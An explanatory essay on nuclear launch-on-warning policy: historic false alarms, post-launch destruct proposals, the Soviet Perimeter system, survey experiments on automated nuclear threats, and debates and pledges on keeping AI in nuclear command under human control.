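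Leaders once had even less time to decide. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and in 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that this was enough to assess the warning, consult the president and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the satellites that followed about a decade later increased the warning time to 25 to 30 minutes. Governments could have used the extra time to check warnings, but they also used it to make launch on warning feasible. Blair recalled rehearsing it a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, as the satellites came into service.

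### Bombers turn back, missiles do not

Under positive control, bombers go home if the radio fails, the message is lost or a president cannot decide. A ballistic missile continues to its target because nobody can give it new instructions after it leaves the silo. Lewis writes that a president learns at his first nuclear briefing that he cannot countermand a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false. In Blair's timetable, the point of no return comes at about minute 22, several minutes before the first warhead's arrival or absence would show whether the attack was real.

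American officials understood this before they had many missiles. Around 1960, the National Security Council's planning board thought it "questionable" whether the United States would ever launch irrecallable missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). Despite his letter to the senator, McNamara was blunter in private. A witness recalled him telling an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

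The first integrated American war plan made little use of the bombers' advantage. President Eisenhower approved SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, in late 1960. It combined the separate target lists of the air force and navy into one attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, with more than 3,000 nuclear weapons if the forces had time to prepare. Its 14 options differed mainly in how many hours the forces had to prepare. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy in a September 1961 briefing that the planners had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole, and that leaving out targets would make it less effective.

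John Rubel, a Pentagon official, later described an earlier briefing at which somebody asked General Power whether the planners could spare China if the Chinese were not in the war. Power said they could, but he hoped nobody would think of it because it would wreck the plan. Like Moltke with the Kaiser, he objected to changing his plan for political reasons.

A president could halt SIOP-62 while the bombers were waiting for the order to attack, but apparently not afterwards. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command at the RAND Corporation at the time, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that crews had no code for a stop order once they had received the order to attack. He was given two reasons for this, that the Soviets might learn the code and send the whole force home, and that a president might lose his nerve. If he was right, the planners chose to make the attack irrevocable even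 though bombers can physically be recalled.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reproduces the report in which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that their satellites were working normally and reporting nothing. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but no radar had detected any. The officers formally judged the warning false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off by then or soon afterwards. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce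 the fault.

A more dramatic version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In it, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gets a call at three in the morning telling him that 2,200 missiles are coming. He is a minute away from waking Carter when a final call cancels the alarm. This account may combine two incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an alarm about a submarine missile off Oregon, which left Brzezinski's assistant wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

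On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD began inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have been all zeros. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the times. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes its bomber crews had orders to start their engines. After six minutes it showed 2,020 missiles from another source. After twelve, the Pentagon's screen began showing missiles too, and it soon showed that 220 had already landed, although none had.

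The duty officers suspected an error from the start, because the same boards carried direct readings from the satellites and radars, and these were blank. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, adds that the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. Even so, the formal conference ended only after 32 minutes, slightly longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. The fault recurred on 6 June, and crews started their engines again.

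The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles about 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and did not report an attack, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). He knew the system was untried and reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. He told the BBC thirty years later that he had been sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

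Petrov had less evidence to work with than the Americans. They could check a second kind of sensor immediately, but the missiles reported to him would have taken some time to rise above the horizon of Soviet radars. His argument about the small number of missiles was sensible but not conclusive, since an enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy the leadership or blind the radars.

The last of the four alarms, on 25 January 1995, began with a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights, and for the first few minutes it looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first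 time, though some Russian specialists suspect he exaggerated. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea about 24 minutes after launch. Relations with Washington were fairly good at the time, and Chatham House researchers studied this case alongside those of 1983 partly to compare how the political climate affected decisions.

### Did people save the day by breaking the rules?

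The American political scientist Nathan Orlando argues in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026) that human departures from procedure have been the real safeguard. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, quotes the article at length. Orlando thinks deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to think again, and that an operator's doubt, fear and caution help to preserve all three, even though they look like defects. His best example is Petrov. Procedure required Petrov to report the apparent attack, and Orlando thinks that if he had, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch.

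That "almost certainly" is doubtful, because a warning from Petrov would have been only one of several steps toward a launch. It would have gone to other officers, who could have waited to see whether radar confirmed it, and the country's leaders would have had to agree to launch. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners also still had the option of riding out an attack before retaliating.

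The other alarms don't fit the argument very well either. In 1979 and 1980 officers compared the displays with the sensors and held the conferences their rules required. In June 1980 the rule was more likely than the people to cause an overreaction. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, and his superiors later told him to compare the two sources of data first. In 1995 the Russian system passed the warning up to the president, as its designers intended. People's judgement mattered in all four cases, but only Petrov clearly had to break a rule to use it.

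The larger difficulty is that we can study only the alarms that people survived. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980 American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went up to the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the level that includes the president. Brown concluded that human safeguards worked. But if each of the 147 had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all, so the record does not rule out a failure rate that nobody would tolerate. These alarms also provide no evidence of how a president would judge a false warning.

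They also depended on conditions that might not hold next time. Scott Sagan has pointed out that officers might have been jumpier if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them triggered its own threat assessment. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have shown launches too.

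### Why most alarms are false

Designers of a warning system have to choose how sensitive to make it. They want to avoid missing a real attack, so they accept many false signals. Attacks are also extremely rare, so almost every alarm will be false even if the system is very good. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is one in a million, that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that it gives a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a million such days there will be about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alarm is real is

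0.000001 × 0.99 / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 999 times out of a thousand, though his country would not thank him for the other one.

If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a given day to one in a thousand, a million such days would bring 990 detected attacks and 999 false alarms. An alarm from the same machine would then be about 50 per cent likely to be real. False alarms would probably also become more common with so many forces on the move, which would lower the figure. This is why the calm handling of alarms in quiet years is a poor guide to how people would handle them in a crisis.

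A second sensor helps. Suppose the radars miss only one real attack in a hundred, and they show nothing when incoming missiles should be visible. That would happen in about ten of the 990 real attacks and nearly all of the 999 false ones, so the chance of a real attack falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. But in Blair's timetable the radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, and a president who decides at minute 11 may do so without it. The two sensors must also fail independently. A chip that corrupts the messages after both sensors have reported can make them seem to agree.

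### Destroying a missile after launch

A missile launched on a false alarm cannot be recalled, but perhaps it could be destroyed in flight. Range safety officers can already do this in tests if a missile strays off course. The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed equipping armed missiles to be destroyed in the same way. His main concern was accidental and unauthorised launches, and he noted that in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident. As far as he could discover, neither had built the means to do so.

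In Frankel's scheme, sensors detect the launch and report it to a control centre, and whoever has the authority to launch decides whether to abort. If the decision is to abort, the centre sends a code by satellite to a receiver on the warhead's re-entry vehicle. Frankel calculated that the satellite would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts. The other country also has to be convinced that the abort is real, because it will have seen the launch and may be preparing to retaliate. It might suspect that an ordinary explosion was a trick, so he suggested a very small nuclear explosion high in space, whose X-rays it could detect for itself.

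Critics object that an enemy who obtained the code could destroy a genuine retaliatory strike in flight. SIOP-62's planners are said to have had a similar fear about their bombers. Frankel's first answer is that the code would be hard to guess. It is a random 32-bit number, one of about 4.3 billion, so if the receiver accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has roughly one chance in 43 million. Spies are a greater danger, so he proposed changing the codes regularly and storing pieces of each in different places.

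His second, more ingenious answer is a "disable code" that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. Once the president has irrevocably decided on war, the control centre can send this code to make any stolen destruct code worthless.

This works for a deliberate war, but Frankel excludes launch on warning, where the point is to be able to abort while the authorities find out whether the attack is real. If it is real, the missiles fly for about 20 minutes with their receivers on, and an enemy who has stolen the codes can abort them. The protection is therefore missing when recall would be most valuable. Splitting up the codes would still limit how many missiles a spy could betray, so the objection is not fatal. But a president would have to weigh a small risk of losing part of his retaliation against a small risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former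 national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

If the United States launched on a false alarm, Russian satellites would detect hundreds of incoming missiles, and Russian leaders would also have only a few minutes to respond. They would have to believe an American promise to destroy the missiles before they saw it kept. A president who thinks he can take a launch back may also order one more readily. Frankel doubted that any leader would play chicken in this way, but he also argued that the ability to abort would make launch on warning a more credible deterrent, which it could hardly do without making a launch seem more likely.

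### Should the option stay?

Supporters of launch on warning argue mainly that it deters attack. Missiles in silos are a tempting target if an attacker can count on hitting them before they are launched. In 1970 Harold Brown, who later supported adding the option to the war plan as defence secretary, thought the possibility of launch on warning would make attacking them "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea. The option can deter an attack even if the president does not intend to use it. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning said that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure what it would do.

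In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They accept that haste increases the risk of miscalculation, but argue that a president can always decline to launch, and that in some circumstances waiting would leave the country worse off. They would reduce the pressure to decide quickly by improving early warning, training the advisers the president would consult, and making the nuclear forces and their communications harder to destroy.

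Critics of launch on warning have often been insiders. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In 1979 William Odom told his White House superiors that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would mostly hit "empty Soviet silos", since the Soviet missiles would already have left. A critique from the same administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but argued that policy should not require him to.

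The need to launch on warning depends on how far submarines can replace the silo missiles. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who waits would probably lose most of the land-based missiles but would still have enough weapons at sea to destroy Russia as a functioning country. An attacker who knows this gains little from hitting the silos. The Japan Times (2017) reported a proposal by nuclear strategists to scrap the land-based missiles, which would remove the pressure to fire them early.

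The best reply is that surviving submarines deter nobody if no one can order them to fire, and an attack might kill the president or cut his links to the fleet. This worry is serious, but it is a reason to build command posts and radio links that would survive an attack, and to settle in advance who takes over. Launching within ten minutes is a poor substitute, especially because the attack most likely to kill the president, from a submarine close to the coast, would also leave him no time to launch.

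The United States has kept the option to launch on warning under several presidents who disliked it. George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert risked an accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller part in planning, but neither changed the missiles' readiness. Russia appears to rely on warning at least as heavily. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin described a policy of striking back once the warning system confirms that missiles are heading for Russian territory, and Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about such a launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia also usually keeps fewer missile submarines at sea than the United States does, so it would lose more of its force by waiting.

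## Automated retaliation and AI in nuclear command

A few nuclear strategists have wondered whether it might be better to have no way to stop, though most of the leaders and officers in the earlier cases would have liked one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American physicist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer connected to sensors all over the United States and to enough nuclear explosives to kill everyone on earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs went off over the country, the computer would detonate all the explosives. The president could not stop it, so an enemy could not hope that he would be too afraid to retaliate.

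Kahn did not want anyone to build the Doomsday Machine. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine met the first few criteria very well, and engineers might even make it fairly safe against accidents, but nobody could control it. If deterrence failed once, for any reason, everyone would die. Kahn reported that almost nobody he discussed it with would accept that risk in exchange for a more reliable threat.

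### Giving up the choice

The doomsday machine is an extreme solution to the problem of making nuclear threats credible. When two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack, neither can easily threaten nuclear war over anything less than its own survival, because both know that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling's solution was for a country to give up some of its freedom to back down, or to take steps that might escalate beyond its control. He had worried that bombers in the air might force a president's decision, but he also saw that the same loss of control could be useful in bargaining.

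Kahn illustrated the idea in *On Escalation* (1965) with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver throws his steering wheel out of the window. The other has to swerve if he sees this, but if he isn't looking, or has just thrown away his own wheel, they both die.

Suppose a country gains *G* by crossing an opponent's red line, loses *L* if the threatened strike follows, and puts the probability of a strike at *q*. It will cross the line if

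*q* < *G*/*L*

If the country gains 10 by crossing and loses 100 if it is struck, it will cross unless it thinks the chance of a strike, *q*, is above 10 per cent. A leader may be unable to convince anyone that the chance is even that high if carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A machine that nobody can switch off might raise *q* almost to 1.

Automation is less attractive for the country making the threat. When a leader's bluff fails, he can accept the embarrassment and do nothing, but when an automated threat fails, the weapons go off. Suppose automation raises the chance that the opponent gives way from 50 to 90 per cent. The threatening country wins 40 percentage points more often, but the remaining 10 per cent of cases end in nuclear war. Automation is then worthwhile only if the benefit of winning is more than a quarter as large as the harm from that war. This calculation leaves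 out false triggers, which could start a war even after the opponent had given way.

A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is different, because it would be carried out only after a nuclear war had begun. The only automated system anyone is known to have built was for this kind of retaliation.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter, often nicknamed "Dead Hand", on duty in 1985. Western readers learned of it in the 1990s, largely through Bruce Blair and a retired Soviet colonel, Valery Yarynich, who had worked on it. The first four steps below are based on *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), and the last two on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

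1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders activate the system, which is dormant in normal times.
2. Radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If it does, the leaders are presumably alive and can give their own orders.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a protected bunker.
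5. The officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
6. As the rockets fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to whatever missiles have survived, and those missiles take off.

In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent a launch order to an intercontinental missile at Baikonur, and the missile launched. A system that uses command rockets can still leave the decision to people. The United States kept similar radio-carrying missiles until 1991 so that commanders could send an order even if an attack had destroyed every other means of sending one. Perimeter is unusual because of steps 2 to 4, in which instruments establish that the country is under attack and that its leaders cannot be reached.

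Former Soviet officials have given incompatible accounts of step 4. An American contractor interviewed several of them in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once its sensors detected the right combination of light, radiation and pressure. General Andrian Danilevich said planners had considered automatic launch but never adopted it. The missile designer Viktor Surikov said his colleagues had designed such a system but the military leadership rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that Perimeter needed people. His testimony and the accounts from Danilevich and Surikov make it more likely that the system relied on officers, but the officers might not have been much of a check. Their instructions covered the situation they would have faced, sitting in a sealed bunker with instruments showing nuclear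 explosions and nobody answering the telephone.

Perimeter's current condition is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, and a former chief of staff of those forces said in 2018 that it had been improved. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand in a social media post. This did not obviously intimidate Trump, who announced the next day that he was moving two submarines in response.

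Perimeter does not fit Schelling's logic well, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Dr Strangelove, in Kubrick's 1964 film, complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. Perimeter was evidently meant more to ensure retaliation than to advertise it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, therefore call it "fundamentally *defensive*".

Yarynich thought the system also made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait. A leader with an ambiguous warning and ten minutes left no longer had to choose between firing at once and perhaps losing the chance to fire. He could switch on Perimeter and see whether anything landed. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would do nothing. Automating the last step would therefore have given leaders more time to decide whether to launch. This is a serious argument, though there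 is no record of a Soviet leader using Perimeter this way.

Perimeter was also harder to trigger by mistake than launch on warning. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 could not have set it off, because no bomb had exploded. But a single bomb in Moscow would cause both an explosion and a loss of communications. If these were unrelated events, each with a chance of one in a thousand, both would happen together one time in a million. Because one bomb would cause both, the combination is more likely than that. The bomb might be an accident, a terrorist attack or a strike by a third country. If the system was already on because of a crisis with the United States, the surviving missiles would probably go there anyway.

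### Testing an automated threat

A country could also use automation to coerce other countries. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. They ran three survey experiments to test whether British people would take the threat more seriously if a computer were in charge of carrying it out.

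In the first experiment, half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that Russian AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. The second experiment left out the sentences about who made the final decision, since a real system might have an override. The third used this milder wording with members of Parliament. Because there were few of them, each MP saw both versions in random order.

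| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 British adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of a strike | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Effect on willingness to cross Russia's line | Down; "strongly opposed" rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent | Down, not significant | Support down about 9 points |
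| Effect on the expected chance of an accidental strike | Up 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The first study supports the theory well, but the results from the MPs, who are closer to the people who would actually decide, do not. The MPs put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, but were less willing to cross the line when a computer controlled the weapons. If automation works by making threats more believable, they should also have thought a strike more likely in that version. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the other side, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Either could be true, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed both explanations after seeing the result.

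Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. The result is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), but the other two comparisons between automated and ordinary threats were not. Schwartz and Horowitz write in their August 2026 article that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". This is a fair summary of the first study, but the second found clear evidence only that automated threats were more credible, and the third only that they made respondents more willing to back down.

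Making the threat explicit also affected the MPs more than automating it did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18.

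The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of the strategy, which is making the threat credible. Participants were told as a fact that the system was switched on, but a real government would have to work out whether Russia had built it, activated it and left itself no way to turn it off. Russia could demonstrate the system in a test, but it could hardly prove that there was no off switch. If there might be one, then Putin is still making the decision, and the threat is no more credible than it was without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a doubtful claim may frighten people, because there is some chance that it is true. That may be so, but the experiments did not measure how much of the effect remains when people doubt the claim.

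Between 42 and 47 per cent of the first sample still supported crossing the line, depending on which version they read. If NATO governments felt the same way, a machine that really could not be stopped would quite often carry out the threat.

### What a false trigger would cost

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and they list several ways it could go wrong. Automation can fail, as when Boeing's automated flight-control software on the 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Software that learns from examples would have none to learn from, because two nuclear-armed powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. It can also be hard to tell why such software reached a conclusion, whereas engineers can read the rules of a system like Perimeter.

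An enemy might also hack the command system. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics, and gave some teams a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. Many used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams that could hack the system launched a nuclear attack. People who think they have disabled an enemy's ability to retaliate may see a chance to strike, so connecting more software to the weapons could make an attack more likely, even if the software was meant to deter one.

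An automatic system also removes the chance to discover a mistake. One that launched on warning would have fired in June 1980 before officers could dismiss the false alarm. If such a system had a one in a thousand chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 40 years would be about 4 per cent. To justify automation, a government would have to believe that it reduced the risk of deliberate attack by at least that much. The risk may already be lower than that, because submarines make such an attack suicidal.

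### An American dead hand

In an August 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", with its responses worked out in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were shortening the time in which a president could detect an attack and respond, and that an enemy might destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. They have since repeated the argument in a second article.

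The proposal addresses a real problem, since a missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave a president no time to launch. But unlike Perimeter, which waits for an explosion, the machine would have to act on warning to respond before the first warheads destroy the command system. It would depend on the same sensors and displays that have already produced several false alarms, with nobody in a position to notice that the numbers look odd.

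In September 2019 General Jack Shanahan, who was running the Pentagon's new centre for AI, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI. Two officials from the Biden administration argued against an American dead hand at more length in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview. Chris McGuire, who had been the State Department's lead expert on Russian nuclear weapons, thought that Russia had automated because it did not trust its people to launch. The United States has trained its crews to obey and has planned extensively for the death of a president, so automation would add substantial risk for little benefit.

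McGuire's argument is persuasive about the need for a machine, but it weakens the case for seeing the crews as a safeguard, because the more certain everyone is to follow an order, the less likely anyone is to question a mistaken one. His colleague Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, responded to a similar worry by saying that the system should not depend on one person refusing to turn a key. He would put the safeguards earlier, in the quality of the information that reaches the president. Vaddi also pointed out that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer decades ago, without AI. It didn't, because using nuclear weapons is a political decision that depends on much more than which targets are left.

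The case against a dead hand is strongest while submarines can hide. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that they will not stay hidden for long, because AI could pick out the faint traces of a large vessel in data from satellite and undersea sensors. He thinks the United States cannot count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, though he accepts that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, Lowther and McGiffin's argument for a dead hand will be stronger in 2035 than it was in 2019, although mobile launchers and tougher communications would still be less dangerous ways to protect the ability to retaliate.

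### Where AI has reached the nuclear forces

There is no public evidence that any country has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. There is some disagreement about how far AI has entered the rest of nuclear command and control. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers, but the department was mostly adopting AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work. It had also used AI to support analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

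*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes a rush to use AI in nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, quotes the head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. The commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped staff interpret vast amounts of data.

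These accounts are compatible. Interpreting data for Strategic Command is very different from launching missiles, and AI can be integral to that work without being the Pentagon's priority. But Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. If it does, AI that officers adopted to follow a conventional war will help shape the information a president sees when deciding about a nuclear one. AI could therefore have considerable influence on nuclear decisions without any large programme to introduce it into nuclear command.

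Early warning is the most promising use of AI in nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reject false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior, which might have helped in 1980. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss.

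Better filtering would make alarms more reliable. In the illustrative crisis used for launch on warning, there were 990 detected attacks and 999 false alarms, so an alarm was about 50 per cent likely to be real. If new software removed nine in ten false alarms but wrongly rejected one in a hundred real attacks, 980 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and an alarm would be 91 per cent likely to be real.

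This is a large improvement, because it removes 899 occasions for a disastrous mistake. But the 100 false alarms that remain are the ones that look most like attacks, and the officers who see them have good reason to trust the machine. Someone in Petrov's position would find it harder to argue that the system was new and unreliable. Agahi also points out that once a missile has been recognised, an officer still has to judge whether it is part of an attack. That judgement depends on politics, exercises and what the other side was recently told.

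### Keeping the decision but losing the options

AI may matter more for advising leaders than for launching weapons. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) expects that a president with little time might receive a menu of "adaptive targeting" options that algorithms had devised after an attack began. The president would make the choice, so a human would be in the loop. But he could choose only from the menu, and a frightened person with seven minutes is unlikely to ask what has been left off. Kimball warns that such menus may leave out the more creative ways of avoiding a war.

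Leaders can find their choices narrowed without computers, as Russian ministers did in July 1914. AI could narrow them in the same way if the people who set it up told it to look for military responses and nobody told it to look for other kinds.

AI could also give leaders more options. In 1914, planning software that could redo Moltke's deployment in an hour would have given the Kaiser a second option. Vaddi imagines AI identifying targets that no longer matter for a president's political aim, or that a nearby explosion has already destroyed. AI might also speed up the analysis of warnings by a few minutes. Much would depend on whether the military gave the president those minutes to think or used them to launch faster.

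People who use such systems may also stop questioning them, a tendency known as automation bias. VRYAN, a Soviet program of the 1980s, is an early example of the danger. It was supposed to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but Schwartz and Horowitz note in their earlier paper that its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. It contributed to the scare of November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Although VRYAN controlled no weapons, it made an existing fear harder to dismiss by presenting it as the result of a calculation.

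Shanahan has made a similar point about modern AI, warning in remarks quoted by Kimball that a system which assembles scattered data into one tidy picture "may create false confidence in the information". An adviser using such a system may see only its conclusion, and not that the satellite and radar reports disagree. A simple precaution would be to keep the sensors' direct readings on the screen, as they were in 1980.

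### Promises of human control

All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have now endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
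| 2022, United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar pledge | Which actions are critical |
| November 2024, United States and China | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | What counts as control, and whether it covers warning, analysis and planning |
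| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | How the president reaches the decision |
| December 2025, UN General Assembly | Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control and stop it from "autonomously" initiating decisions on use | How much oversight is enough, and how anyone would check |
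| February 2026, India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Almost everything else |
| May 2026, Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Where the human acts, and what makes the role decisive |
| May 2026, United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | What the human has to do while informing him |

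McGuire told ChinaTalk that he proposed the American wording in 2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended something similar, and that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird". He thinks it got into the 2022 review partly because officials had more important things to argue about. The statement with China was one sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success because China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. Lawfare notes that Trump has not rescinded it, as far as anyone knows.

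In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia, unlike the other four, had made no such pledge. Russia made one in its report to the NPT conference that spring, although it had earlier objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into treaties because international law does not define them. The American report dropped the word "critical", so as written it covers every action that informs the president, including the routine sorting of satellite data. The Pentagon probably does not intend to have a person approve each of those actions.

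Russia could probably keep Perimeter and honour every pledge in the table, as long as duty officers remained in the bunker. Even a fully automatic version might satisfy some of the pledges, because a leader who switched it on could say that he had made the decision in advance. Congress's phrase "positive human actions" would rule out full automation more clearly, but the law concerns AI, and Perimeter as described needs only sensors and fixed rules. The pledges therefore exclude something like Kahn's machine, which nobody is known to be building, but apply much less clearly to the warning software and planning tools that governments want.

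They also cover the first order to use nuclear weapons better than later orders. McGuire thinks a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects leaders to delegate many later decisions, possibly including further nuclear use. Vaddi gives the example of a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. If the president has approved only the option, it is not obvious who has selected and authorised the targets.

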